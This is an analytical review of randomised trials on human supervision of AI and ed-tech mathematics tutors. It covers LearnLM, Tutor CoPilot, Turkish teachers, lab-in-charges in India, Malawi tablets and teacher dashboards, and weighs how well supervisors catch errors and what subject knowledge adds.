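Eedi had hoped LearnLM would do almost as well as its human tutors and was surprised when it did better. The company's working hypothesis is that experienced teachers spot a misconception and fix it as fast as they can, whereas LearnLM kept prompting pupils to think about where they had gone wrong. One tutor said LearnLM gave the feedback she would give if she had more time.

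### Two hundred drafts and hardly an error

The tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts without editing them. Including drafts with edits of only one or two characters, nearly always to an emoji, raises the figure to 76.4%. A review after the trial found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The team concludes that LearnLM was reliable, which seems fair for this kind of mathematics, where the platform had already identified the error in the answer for the model.

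The same figures are very weak evidence of how well the tutors were checking. On average, each tutor saw about 213 drafts and 0.3 factual errors. There were only five known errors among 17 tutors, so at least twelve tutors never had one to catch. At that error rate, a tutor who read every draft for tone but never checked the mathematics would have had about a three in four chance of finishing the trial without meeting an error, and her approval rate would have looked normal.

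The trial would have needed about 14,500 drafts per tutor to give each tutor even twenty errors to catch. That would take about nine years at the original trial's pace. A quicker way to measure vigilance is to deliberately put some wrong drafts in the queue and keep any that the tutor approves from reaching pupils.

The count of five may also be too low. As the paper describes the review, the tutors went back over the drafts they had edited or rewritten, and the researchers searched those drafts for errors. The count would therefore leave out any error in a draft that a tutor had approved unchanged.

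A long run of good drafts can also encourage automation bias. One tutor told the researchers she had become disappointed when she got a chat without AI suggestions. Her disappointment alone doesn't show dependence, since nothing suggests that her own tutoring had got worse. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had learned from the drafts, for example to ask a pupil why he thought his answer was right. If they also did this in chats without AI drafts, the trial would understate LearnLM's advantage.

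### What the tutors changed

The tutors changed about a quarter of the drafts, which shows they were reading them. The median change was 59 characters. The most common reason was pacing, which accounted for 44.3% of the edits, or roughly 410 drafts. LearnLM's drafts often kept asking questions after the pupil had run out of patience. One tutor described a child who had found the answer and wanted to move on, but the next draft suggested looking more closely at how he had found it.

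Another 19.5% of the edits, about 180, changed the tone. Some tutors took out emojis they thought pupils would find fake. Others greeted a pupil they had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because its instructions contained nothing about earlier chats.

Tutors made about eighty pacing edits for every known factual error. Someone who doesn't know the mathematics could do some of this work, such as noticing that a student is frustrated and rewording the message. But when the student types that he understands now, the supervisor has to decide whether to believe him, and knowing the mathematics helps a lot with that.

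It isn't clear that the edits for pacing helped. If Eedi's hypothesis is right, pupils learned more because LearnLM made them do more of the thinking, so a tutor who cut the questions short may have removed some of the benefit. But a frustrated pupil who gives up learns nothing from the next question. A group with unchecked drafts would have helped to settle this. Without one, the trial can't show whether the tutors saved many chats from going wrong, made no difference or did slight harm.

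Eedi is nevertheless interested in an arrangement with much less checking. Bibi Groot, its head of research on the trial, said in an article carried by the American broadcaster KRDO that AI could become a "front line" tutor, with humans intervening when a pupil derails the conversation or has a misconception the AI can't deal with. The trial didn't test this arrangement, in which the human tutor would be "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

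The tutors were also on call to chat with pupils, rather than running a class as a teacher would. Of the 17 tutors, 14 said the most useful thing about LearnLM was that it let them support several pupils at once.

### Correct messages that don't help

Other recent work also suggests that factual errors are the smaller part of what a supervisor has to catch. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (1 December 2026) reports that AI mathematics teaching is fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026), evidently about the same study, adds that one AI tool struggled to give pupils high-quality feedback. A supervisor who checked only the mathematics would have let most of that feedback through.

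In *TutorMoments-Preview*, Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, tried to measure one way a correct message can still be a bad one. Experienced mathematics teachers read transcripts of real tutoring and marked 520 moments at which the tutor had a choice. The pupil needed an easier way into the problem in half of them and was ready for harder thinking in the rest. The researchers then had language models take over from the tutor at each moment. When told only to tutor well, the models tended to help too much and rarely pushed the pupil.

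The human tutors in the transcripts didn't do well either. They gave suitable help in 46% of the moments that called for it and pushed the pupil in only 18% of those that called for a push. These figures understate how well the tutors did, because the teachers deliberately picked moments where the tutoring could have been better. Still, a supervisor who tends to help too much herself is unlikely to object when a draft does the same, because it will look like good tutoring to her.

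In a separate Cambridge experiment by Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan, pupils aged 16 to 18 at an English sixth-form college worked on hard mathematics questions with a human tutor, an AI tutor or an ordinary internet search (Downes, 2026, *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*). The AI tutor came from Khan Academy, and each pupil did two 20-minute tasks, according to a story by the Chinese news agency Xinhua carried by Eastmoney (*研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师*, 2026). Both the AI and the human tutors gave hints but no answers. The researchers analysed answers from 149 pupils and found that the AI tutor may have helped pupils to keep trying but did less than human tutors to help them master the problems or to reduce their stress.

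In the sixth-form experiment, apparently nobody vetted the AI's messages, and the AI did worse than human tutors. In the LearnLM trial, experts vetted every message, and the AI did at least as well as the experts did alone. The vetting could explain the difference, but the sixth-form pupils were also older, used different software and had to solve hard questions in one sitting, and any of these could explain it too.

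### Suggestions for less experienced tutors

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which the people who decided were less skilled than expert teachers, a case the LearnLM trial can't shed light on. The tutors were full-time staff of FEV Tutor, an American company that taught by chat, and had worked there for about two years on average. FEV had trained them not to give answers away at once, but earlier research had found that they often did, or just told the pupil to try again.

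The trial ran from late March to mid-May 2024 in a large school district in the southern United States. It included 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 (roughly ages 8 to 12) who were behind in mathematics. The trial randomly assigned 388 tutors to get a tool called Tutor CoPilot, while the other 395 worked as usual.

A tutor who wanted help clicked a button. The software removed names from the conversation and sent the most recent messages to a language model, along with instructions describing how experts respond to mistakes. The researchers had written these instructions by asking experienced teachers to think aloud while deciding how to answer a pupil, and turning their reasoning into steps for the model. The tutor then saw three suggested replies. She could send one, edit it, ask for new ones or choose from seven further strategies, such as a different kind of hint, and the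 pupil saw only what she sent.

Suppose a student types that 1/3 + 1/4 is 2/7. A tutor in a hurry might reply "Good try! Check your answer." With the tool, the tutor might see three suggestions: ask how the student got the 7, ask whether 2/7 is more or less than 1/3, or have the student draw both fractions. The tutor may not have thought of any of these, but she can probably recognise a good suggestion.

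Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* points out that LearnLM, by contrast, gave the supervising tutor only one draft. A tutor who gets three drafts at least has to compare them, but that is not quite the same as checking them, since she could pick the best of three poor suggestions. The tool also did nothing until she clicked, so she had to notice for herself that she needed help.

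At the end of a session, pupils took a short test, called an exit ticket, which they had to pass before the next lesson. They passed in 62% of sessions when the tutor didn't have the tool and 66% when the tutor did. For the third of tutors whom FEV had rated lowest, the pass rate was 56% without the tool and 65% with it. For the least experienced third, it was 61% without the tool and 68% with it. Pupils of lower-rated tutors with the tool did at least as well as pupils of higher-rated tutors without it.

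Those gains came from fairly light use. The researchers counted just over 2,000 clicks in the 2,014 sessions with the tool, or about one per session. They also estimate that using the tool, as opposed to having access to it, raised the pass rate by 14 points. Dividing the overall 4-point gain by 14 implies tutors used it in only about three sessions in ten. The 14-point estimate assumes the tool had no effect in the other sessions, which would be wrong if tutors remembered a good question and asked it again without clicking.

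Wang and colleagues also had software classify the tutors' messages. Tutors with the tool asked pupils to explain their thinking about 10% more often and gave about 10% less generic praise. But only about 3% of the roughly 58 tutor messages in a session asked for an explanation, so the increase amounts to about one extra request every six sessions. That seems too small to account for the whole gain, and the suggestions may have improved the messages in ways the classification missed, for instance by making explanations clearer.

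In interviews, some tutors said the suggestions were "too smart" for the pupil's grade, so they had to simplify them. This depended more on knowing what a nine-year-old can follow than on knowing advanced mathematics. The trial measured pupils' results and tutors' language, but not how often tutors sent on suggestions they should have rejected.

The gains also didn't clearly carry over to pupils' end-of-year mathematics scores, which showed no statistically significant improvement. The researchers had planned to judge the tool by these scores, but FEV matched pupils with whichever tutor was free, so most pupils had some sessions with the tool and some without. The researchers therefore switched their main analysis to the exit tickets. They roughly project that a full year with the tool would produce a gain of 0.024 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the ranking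 to about the 51st percentile.

### Materials for classroom teachers

In the third trial, weaker teachers did worse with AI. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, released in June 2026, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave some teachers in a chain of Turkish middle and high schools an AI assistant and left others to teach as usual. The trial tested what happens when teachers of different strength decide what to do with an AI's drafts. It did not involve an adaptive tutor, since pupils never used the AI.

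The trial ran for ten weeks in spring 2025 with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils (Barshay, 2026, *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*). The schools were private, and the researchers had adapted the assistant to the national curriculum. In a critical essay, *Efficient ≠ Good*, the educational psychologist Paul Kirschner adds that the assistant ran on GPT-4o and that some of the teachers also got weekly reminders showing how much they had used it. Kirschner has long been sceptical of claims that technology will transform schools, and the trial suits his argument, but he reports its numbers in useful detail.

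Pupils whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation fell by 0.11 SD, enough to move a median pupil to about the 46th percentile. The fall was larger among pupils whose teachers already used AI heavily. Average achievement did not change.

Kirschner reports, however, that achievement fell by 0.129 SD and confidence by 0.183 SD among the pupils of lower-performing teachers. He reports no statistically reliable harm among the pupils of stronger teachers, and perhaps a small gain. The achievement scores came from external exams, so harsher marking by lower-performing teachers can't explain the fall.

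Kirschner thinks that stronger teachers judged, rejected and adapted what the AI wrote, while weaker ones relied on it instead of thinking for themselves. Alp Sungu, the lead author, told Barshay that he suspects much the same. Records of what teachers typed fit this view fairly well. About two-thirds of the conversations were requests for materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams, and far fewer dealt with pupils' misconceptions. The median conversation had only two teacher prompts.

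But a short conversation doesn't prove that the teacher used the result unchanged. She might have copied a worksheet into a document and spent an hour rewriting it. The researchers didn't observe lessons or analyse the materials that teachers used, so they can't tell who edited. The LearnLM trial recorded every edit but, unlike this one, had no weak supervisors.

The researchers may also have misidentified the weaker teachers, because they relied on pupils' marks from before the trial. Low marks may reflect a difficult class as well as poor teaching. If so, the result may mean that AI-written materials are poorly suited to low-attaining pupils, whoever teaches them.

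The exams also had a ceiling, as Kirschner notes, with many pupils scoring close to the maximum. Such exams are poor at detecting changes among the best pupils. If most of those pupils had strong teachers, the exams could have missed some harm in their classes, which would make the gap between strong and weak teachers look larger than it was.

The teachers without the assistant could use other AI tools, so the trial tested one particular tool rather than AI in general. The measured effects are probably smaller than they would have been in a comparison with no AI.

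Sungu and colleagues describe the result as a principal-agent problem, in which one person acts on behalf of others but doesn't bear the consequences of a bad decision. Here, the teacher saves preparation time while her pupils get a duller lesson. On average, teachers' views on whether AI helps or harms learning did not change over the trial, although heavy users became more pessimistic and light users more optimistic. A school that asked its teachers whether the assistant was working would therefore have got no clear warning.

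### Why weaker practitioners gained in one trial and lost in another

The weakest tutors gained most from Tutor CoPilot, but in Turkey it was the weakest teachers' pupils whose achievement fell. Some possible explanations for this difference fit the evidence better than others.

The length of the trials explains little of the difference in their results, since one lasted seven weeks and the other ten. The tests they used matter much more. Tutor CoPilot improved scores on a short test at the end of the session, but Wang and colleagues found no significant gain on the end-of-year test, which is closer to the Turkish exams. The results therefore conflict less than they seem to, and Sungu and colleagues might have found no harm if they had only tested pupils at the end of each lesson. Still, finding no significant gain on one exam is different from finding a loss on another, and the choice of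 test can't explain why weaker teachers' pupils did worse.

One tool gave live suggestions and the other produced finished materials, which probably also matters. A tutor who sends a poor suggestion often finds out within a minute, because the pupil replies that he's lost, and the mistake affects only one message to one child. A teacher who generates a worksheet before a lesson may not find out that it is too hard until thirty pupils are stuck on it, and may never find out if it is merely dull.

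Tutor CoPilot's suggestions replaced replies such as "Good try!", which most tutors could do without, whereas the Turkish assistant may have replaced lesson preparation. Kirschner argues that preparation is when teachers work out what their pupils already know and where they will go wrong. On that view, a weak teacher could be worse off even with a better worksheet than she would have written herself, because she no longer had to think about the topic before teaching it. This is plausible, but the trial did not measure how much preparation the teachers did.

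The two tools also differed in who supplied the expertise. A tutor using Tutor CoPilot didn't have to know what to ask for, because experts had already decided which responses to a mistake were worth suggesting, and she chose from their list. The Turkish assistant could draw on the curriculum, but the teacher had to think of the request. A teacher who doesn't realise that her pupils add numerators and denominators separately will ask for, and get, twenty questions on adding fractions instead of a worksheet that deals with that mistake.

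The LearnLM trial fits this explanation because its platform also supplied the misconception and gave the model instructions for responding. Ai2's results fit it too, since models given only a general instruction to tutor well tended to help too much. A tool that brings expert questions to a non-specialist is therefore probably safer for her than one that waits for her requests. This is a judgement from trials that differ in country, subject, age group and much else, and no single trial has tested it.

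"Weaker" also meant different things. FEV's ratings came from people who had watched a sample of each tutor's sessions, whereas the Turkish measure came from pupils' marks. A low-rated FEV tutor had been through the company's training and worked with one child at a time, so she may have had more in common with an average Turkish teacher than with a struggling one.

A trial could separate these explanations by sending the same AI drafts at random to experts, to non-specialists or straight to pupils. Including some deliberately wrong drafts would show who catches them. None of these trials randomly assigned supervisors of different skill.

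The follow-up to the LearnLM trial improves on the original in some respects. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) registers a plan for about 1,200 pupils in ten UK schools. Each pupil will get the same kind of help for a whole term and take an independent standardised test before and after. Some pupils will get fixed content and some will get a human tutor. Two larger groups will get an AI tutor, and in one of them the AI will also have information about each pupil's past work and misconceptions. Expert tutors will supervise the AI in both groups, so even a clear success wouldn't show whether staff at a school without such experts could do the job.

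## Randomised trials of supervision by staff who are not subject specialists

The supervising adult may still matter a great deal when software both picks the tasks and explains them, even though she has no drafts to approve. The best evidence of this comes from a trial in government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India, which Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026) report in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*.

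### The lab-in-charge in Uttar Pradesh

In 2022 the state's social welfare department began offering Khan Academy's free videos and exercises to 105 of its schools. Mathematics teachers got two training sessions and a helpline, and the most active schools won awards. Only 44% of the 27,309 registered pupils opened the program in the 2023-24 school year. Setting up accounts took a long time and the internet sometimes failed. Teachers also had several other programmes to run, and nobody had shown them that this one worked.

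The researchers then randomly chose 28 of 83 schools to get a "lab-in-charge", a person whose only job was to make sure pupils used Khan Academy. The other 55 schools kept the software but had no lab-in-charge. The trial covered grades 6 to 8 and ran for 31 weeks from August 2024.

The lab-in-charges were part-time contractors who worked two to four days a week. The programme found most of them through advertisements in local newspapers and chose them after several interviews. They then received weekly online sessions, some training modules and materials over WhatsApp. The paper mentions no requirement for them to have studied mathematics or trained as teachers.

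The supervising staff ran two Khan Academy sessions a week for every class. They showed pupils how to use the tablets, stopped them from switching to games, and followed up on power cuts and broken connections. They also ran a campaign that rewarded pupils for practising every week, with prizes ranging from certificates to earphones.

The lab-in-charges also chose content. At first they assigned units that the mathematics teachers had just finished. Later they switched for about six weeks to "bridge courses" on gaps from earlier grades, and after that they had pupils take unit tests and practise the units they had done badly on. Following that last rule takes no knowledge of mathematics, since anyone who sees a low score on decimals can assign more decimals. The schools seem to have followed the same sequence, so it probably came from the programme's plan rather than each lab-in-charge's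 judgement. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe no case in which a lab-in-charge decided that a score was misleading or that an exercise was wrong for a particular child.

Pupils in schools with a lab-in-charge used Khan Academy for 47.4 minutes a week, compared with 7.2 minutes in the other schools. They scored 0.44 SD higher on an independent agency's mathematics test, enough to move a median pupil to the 67th percentile. Strong and weak pupils both gained.

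But the 0.44 leaves out most of the schools where the programme failed. Five of the 28 schools gave up because they lacked devices, internet or support, and the researchers dropped four of those from this analysis on suspicion of cheating on the initial test. With all five included, the gain was 0.33 SD. A state considering hiring lab-in-charges would probably see a gain closer to 0.33 SD, because some of its schools will have bad internet too.

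There are other reasons for caution. Even in the larger sample, about 44% of registered pupils didn't take the final test. The schools without a lab-in-charge lost some of the encouragement they had received the year before, which may have widened the gap in use. One of the three authors works for Khan Academy. About 15 of the 37 extra minutes of weekly practice took place outside school hours, so part of the gain may come from doing more mathematics.

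Pupils with a lab-in-charge also became proficient in about three skills per hour of practice, compared with two elsewhere. J-PAL's *Strengthening Implementation of Computer-assisted Learning (CAL) to Improve Student Math Outcomes*, a summary from the research network that supported the trial, suggests that the lab-in-charges helped pupils use their time productively. The bridge courses could also have produced some of the difference, because a thirteen-year-old should get through fifth-grade skills faster than eighth-grade ones.

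### Mindspark in Rajasthan

Mindspark, an Indian program for mathematics and Hindi, sets each pupil's pathway itself, whereas in Uttar Pradesh people set much of it. The program estimates each pupil's level with a diagnostic test and then chooses tasks at that level. Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, tested it in 80 government schools in Rajasthan, 40 of which got a computer lab and the software. About 6,500 pupils in grades 1 to 8 used it, in periods that replaced between a quarter and a half of their ordinary lessons in the two subjects.

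A lab-in-charge, hired locally for about $150 a month, looked after the laptops and helped pupils log in, but was "neither trained nor expected" to teach the subject. The regular teacher was meant to accompany the pupils, keep them working and answer their questions, and had a dashboard that showed their progress and gaps. After 18 months, pupils in these schools were 0.22 SD ahead in mathematics and 0.20 SD ahead in Hindi.

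In the third year, the programme saved money by sharing each lab-in-charge among three or four schools. Use fell to about half the previous year's level. The organisers saw this in the usage data and worked with the schools to fix it. Use had recovered by November, but the total for the year was still about 15% lower than the year before. The learning associated with each hour of use didn't fall. The change was not randomised, but it suggests that the lab-in-charges helped mainly by increasing hours of use.

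Ten more hours on Mindspark were associated with a gain of about 0.07 SD in mathematics. At that rate, the roughly 19 extra hours of Khan Academy in Uttar Pradesh would have produced a gain of about 0.13 SD, far less than the 0.44 SD found there. The comparison is rough because the tests and pupils were different, but the lab-in-charges, the prizes or the closer link to class lessons probably helped in some way beyond adding time on the software.

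In the third year, observers also visited 95 Mindspark periods. The teacher was in the lab 52% of the time and the lab-in-charge 30%, so for at least 18% of the time neither was there. About three-quarters of the pupils were working properly, 11% were guessing or clicking at random, and only 2% were asking the teacher anything. The visits took place after the staff cuts, so the labs may have been better supervised when pupils made the gains of the first 18 months.

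An adult who knows no mathematics can see a child clicking at random and stop him. This keeps order and also helps prevent the learner model from counting lucky guesses as knowledge. Sharing computers creates a similar problem. Where there weren't enough laptops, two pupils worked on one and agreed on their answers. The programme tried to pair pupils with similar scores, but some sat with their friends instead. If a strong pupil supplies the answers, the software may overestimate the weak one. The lab-in-charge can easily see who is doing the thinking, but she will only realise why it matters if she knows that the answers determine the next task.

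It is unclear whether Mindspark's pathways were at the right level. Pupils did no better on their school exams, despite their gains on the researchers' tests. In the second year, over 97% of the mathematics questions Mindspark gave eighth-graders were below their grade, and about half were at fifth-grade level or lower. There was good reason for this, since the software's diagnostic test put the average eighth-grader at about fourth-grade level. But those pupils still had to sit eighth-grade exams, and they now had less class time to prepare for them.

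Whether that pathway was wrong depends partly on what a school values more, this year's exam or filling old gaps, and knowing more mathematics doesn't settle that. Comparing each pupil's questions with the curriculum is a good way to catch software that keeps a capable pupil on easy work, but it would have alarmed a teacher about nearly every eighth-grader in Rajasthan. She would have had to test the pupils herself to find the few who really were being held back.

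The teachers seem to have understood the trade-off. Of the 141 surveyed, 88% said that Mindspark had substantially improved learning, but only 32% said that it helped pupils do well in exams. The developers added optional worksheets for each grade after feedback from teachers, which is a modest example of oversight by people who knew the curriculum.

### Tablets in Malawi

*Impacts of a 2-year education technology program on early primary learning* (Levesque, Bardack and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of onecourse, a tablet program for early reading and mathematics, with 578 children in two schools in Malawi. The trial randomly assigned children to use the program for reading, to use it for mathematics or to have only their normal lessons. Ordinary primary school teachers supervised the software. They presumably knew how to teach reading and arithmetic, so they were non-specialists mainly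 in AI.

The schools hired no new staff. Their teachers received technical training and then took turns supervising. Up to 60 children at a time used solar-charged tablets in a dedicated room for 40 minutes a day. With 60 children, a teacher would have at most 40 seconds for each. It is hard to imagine a teacher checking pathways under these conditions, however well she knows the subject.

After two school years interrupted by Covid closures, the children were ahead of the comparison group by 0.37 SD in reading and 0.54 SD in mathematics. They had also spent more time on these subjects, because they left various other classes to use the tablets. The researchers had picked the two schools deliberately and say that the results don't generalise to all of Malawi. Four of the five authors worked for Imagine Worldwide, an organisation that supports the use of the tablets in schools. Children had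 also made gains in earlier, shorter trials in Malawi.

The government has since made onecourse a national programme. Imagine Worldwide's *Building Education Foundations through Innovation & Technology (BEFIT) Year 1* (2024) covers the first 500 schools and about 247,000 pupils. The share of pupils who counted as at least beginning readers rose from 6% to 18% during the year, but there was no comparison group without tablets, so the rise includes whatever pupils would have learned without them. Schools that started in September had more time with the tablets than schools that started in January, but the differences between the two groups' gains weren't statistically significant.

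Supervisors in these schools spend about ten minutes of each 30-minute session handing out and collecting tablets. The programme has still grown quickly, to more than 1,000 schools and 680,000 pupils, according to *Tablets transform early learning*, a report in the Malawian newspaper The Nation. The report also describes a school for deaf children where teachers translate the tablets' spoken instructions into sign language. These teachers had to know their pupils to see that the software didn't suit them, but they didn't need to know how the software worked. *Primary education project boosts literacy in Kasungu*, also in The Nation, reports that only 92 of Kasungu district's 394 primary schools have the programme and that some tablets are damaged.

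A much larger trial is under way. AEA RCT Registry's *Last Mile Education Technology* (2026) describes a plan that began with 348 schools, 125 of which get tablets. Most of these 125 schedule 150 minutes a week on them, and 25 schedule about twice that. The trial runs until January 2028 and will follow the schools as Imagine Worldwide hands management over to the government, when supervision might weaken. The listed outcomes include teachers' practices, job satisfaction and confidence, but not whether teachers notice when a child is on unsuitable tasks.

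### Student coaches for American teachers

*Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning Effectively* (Oreopoulos, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) reports two American trials in which mathematics teachers stayed in charge of their own classes and less qualified people coached them. The coaches were mainly undergraduate and graduate students of economics or education, and they received two training sessions. In the longer trial, in Arlington, Texas, each coach met a few teachers online every week, usually for about half an hour. The coaches helped teachers to plan practice on Khan Academy, read the data and pick out struggling pupils.

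The Arlington trial lasted a school year and included 224 teachers and nearly 11,000 pupils. Across all grades, coaching had no statistically significant effect on state test scores. In grades 3 to 6, scores rose by between 0.12 and 0.17 SD, depending on the statistical method. In grades 7 and 8 there was no gain, and pupils practised for about 8 minutes a week, compared with 35 in the lower grades. The older pupils had shorter mathematics lessons and their teachers had less freedom to rearrange the day, and a weekly call with a student coach could do little to change either.

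The other trial, in Nashville, lasted a week. Each pupil practised one of two topics on Khan Academy and then took a short quiz on both. Pupils did 0.22 SD better on the topic they had practised. This shows that practising a topic for a week is better than not practising it, but it provides little evidence about whether coaching helps.

Oreopoulos and colleagues conclude that the gains were concentrated in classes that averaged at least 35 minutes of practice a week. Their own Nashville results are less clear-cut:

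| Average practice in the class that week | Pupils | Gain on the practised topic |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 minutes | 25 | 0.08 SD (not significant) |
| 5 to 35 minutes | 500 | 0.16 SD |
| 35 to 50 minutes | 318 | 0.27 SD |
| 50 to 100 minutes | 283 | 0.27 SD |

Classes that practised for less than 35 minutes a week gained too, and 25 pupils are far too few to show that very short practice is useless. J-PAL's *The Impact of Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning* also notes that practice time wasn't assigned at random. A teacher who gets her class to practise for 50 minutes every week may well be better organised in other ways. So 35 minutes is a sensible target for a school, but the trials don't show that it is a threshold.

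In Arlington, progress on exercises seemed to matter more than time spent. Among pupils in the same class, those who completed or improved on more exercises did better on the state test, and once the researchers took this into account, extra minutes made no difference. Some teachers nevertheless graded pupils by the minute, so that 55 minutes out of a target of 60 earned 55 out of 60, which a pupil could get by leaving a video running.

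Other teachers did something much closer to oversight. One noticed that some pupils weren't progressing, sat down with them at a table and found that they were skipping the videos and going straight to exercises they didn't understand. She could see on the dashboard that they were stuck, but she had to watch them work to find out why. She was a mathematics teacher, though she didn't need mathematics to discover this.

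### Securing use and judging decisions

The lab-in-charges in India made sure that pupils had time and working equipment, and that they made an effort. This takes organisation, some technical skill and enough authority to make a class of teenagers stop playing a game. The Uttar Pradesh trial is strong evidence that people without any stated background in mathematics can do this, and that pupils learn considerably more as a result when the software is decent. A school that can't find a mathematics teacher to run its computer room should therefore have someone else run it.

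The Uttar Pradesh trial can't show whether a mathematics teacher would add anything in the same job, because no school was assigned one. It compared having a lab-in-charge with not having one. An experiment in El Salvador, summarised by Oreopoulos and colleagues, came closer to testing this, because some pupils had extra lessons on Khan Academy with a teacher and others with a technical assistant. Pupils who used the software did about 0.08 SD better than pupils who had extra lessons from a teacher without it. But test scores at the end of such an experiment reflect everything the adult did, so they can't show whether the adult ever caught the software making a mistake.

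None of these trials measured how many pupils were on a wrong pathway or how often a supervisor noticed, and an average gain can hide many failures. If nine out of ten pupils in Uttar Pradesh had gained 0.49 SD and the tenth had gained nothing because his tasks were at the wrong level, the average would still have been 0.44. Good supervisors might have helped some of those pupils, or there might have been hardly any who needed help.

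The pupils' mathematics teachers could also have noticed mistakes that the lab-in-charges missed. Pupils in Uttar Pradesh had about six mathematics lessons a week, and only two were on Khan Academy. If a pupil learned from the software that 1/3 + 1/4 is 2/7, the mathematics teacher had a fair chance of finding out in a later lesson. Schools that replace subject teachers with guides remove this second check, so the Indian results are poor evidence that such schools are safe.

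Researchers could test fairly cheaply how well staff notice pupils who are working at the wrong level. They could start a few pupils two grades too high or too low, move them to the right level after a week, and compare how many of these cases lab-in-charges and mathematics teachers report. A week of unsuitable work would do a pupil little harm. The difference between the two groups of staff would show what subject knowledge adds.

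### Tested exercises and new explanations

Someone might reply that software like Khan Academy hardly needs this kind of oversight. Its exercises are the same for everyone, so if an answer key is wrong, some of its millions of users will probably complain, and one correction fixes it for all of them. An expert can check each explanation once, before any pupil sees it, so the adult in the room only has to get pupils to use the software.

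This argument probably explains much of why the lab-in-charges could succeed without knowing mathematics. It is also a reason not to generalise their success to LLM tutors, which write a new explanation for each pupil. No expert has checked these explanations, and perhaps only one twelve-year-old will read a bad one. The Uttar Pradesh paper suggests that AI tutors might add to the gains if schools support their use well, but it calls for more research on how to combine the two.

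Well-tested content can still reach the wrong pupil. Even if every question in Mindspark were flawless, an eighth-grader who was ready for algebra would waste his time if the program gave him fourth-grade subtraction. Testing the questions doesn't ensure that each pupil gets the right level. So fixed content removes much of the need to check explanations, but pupils' pathways still need checking.

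An LLM tutor also determines how much help a pupil gets. Like the expert tutors who checked LearnLM's drafts, a lab-in-charge could notice when a child is fed up, but she would find it much harder to spot a fluent explanation that was subtly wrong, or one that did the pupil's thinking for him. If a school introduced an LLM tutor in a room she had run well for a year, her duties would look the same, but she would need to know much more mathematics to carry them out.

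## Experiments on dashboards, explanations and recommendations

A school that can't find a more knowledgeable supervisor for its AI tutor could instead buy software that gives the supervisor more information, such as which pupils are stuck, why the tutor chose a task or what mark an AI would give. Researchers can test whether this information improves teachers' judgement by giving it to some teachers and not others. They can also plant errors in the AI's advice and count how many people catch them, which nobody did in the LearnLM trial.

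### Icons above pupils' heads

In 2018 Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven reported the first experiment in which a live display for teachers helped pupils learn more from an adaptive tutor. The display was a pair of smart glasses called Lumilo, which Holstein and Aleven (2021) describe in detail in *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*. A teacher wearing the glasses saw an icon above each pupil's head, based on the tutor's analysis. A red question mark, for instance, meant that the pupil probably wouldn't master certain skills without help from outside the software. The teacher could select a pupil to see which skills he was struggling with and some of his recent mistakes.

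The researchers tried Lumilo with 343 middle school pupils in 18 classes. The eight teachers had all taught middle school mathematics for at least five years and had used AI tutors before. The researchers randomly divided the classes among three arrangements:

- The teacher walked around and looked over pupils' shoulders as usual.
- She wore simplified glasses, which let her look at any pupil's screen from a distance but showed no icons or analysis.
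- She wore the full version.

Pupils took a 15-minute test on linear equations, worked with the tutor for two lessons and took another test. Among the 286 who attended throughout, those whose teacher wore the full glasses learned most. The simplified glasses also helped somewhat, apparently because pupils work harder when they think someone is watching. According to The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, Holstein suspects that such gains would fade as the novelty wore off.

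With the full glasses, teachers spent much more time with pupils who had started with low scores. Those pupils gained more than similar pupils in the other classes, while high scorers did about the same everywhere. The visits averaged about 24 seconds. Often the teacher didn't explain any mathematics but encouraged the pupil or asked him what he should do next. The experiment included no supervisors who didn't know mathematics. Such a supervisor could do some of what the teachers did, but the teachers also asked why a pupil had subtracted x from the right-hand side, and she'd struggle with that question.

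Lumilo mostly helped by directing busy teachers' attention to where they were needed. It also gave them some means of disagreeing with the software. Holstein and Aleven found that teachers considered the examples of pupils' mistakes very important and used them to second-guess the tutor's diagnosis. In one case the glasses suggested that a seventh-grader was off task. The teacher knew this was out of character, asked how the pupil was feeling and heard about a break-up the weekend before. She needed to know the pupil to interpret the alert, but she might never have asked without it.

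But the icons came from the same software the teacher was supposed to oversee. If a pupil guessed his way past the mastery threshold, the learner model would count the skill as learned, and the teacher might see no reason to visit him. The researchers measured pupils' learning and how teachers spent their time, but not how many of the tutor's mistakes teachers caught. A successor, Lumilo 2, is being developed with nearly $2 million from the US Institute of Education Sciences for 2024 to 2027 (*Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning*, 2024).

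### Getting teachers to look

A more basic problem with ordinary dashboards is that teachers have to open them. Duckworth, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *A national megastudy shows that email nudges to elementary school teachers boost...*, tested 15 sets of weekly emails on 140,461 American teachers with almost three million pupils. The teachers all used Zearn Math, an online program in which pupils must get every question in a closing quiz right before the next lesson. The emails went out over four weeks in autumn 2021, and a comparison group got only reminders about a prize draw.

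The most successful emails prompted teachers to log in each week and check how their pupils were doing. Pupils whose teachers received these emails completed 5.06% more lessons. The best result among 15 interventions is usually due partly to luck, and after correcting for this, the researchers estimated the gain at 3.30%.

This is a small gain for a very cheap intervention. It doesn't show that teachers' judgement improved, because the outcome measured was completed lessons, not performance on an independent test. A teacher who opened the dashboard might have found a pupil on the wrong work and moved him, or might have told the class to hurry up. Telling the class to hurry up is supervision of behaviour, and it would raise the number of completed lessons just as well.

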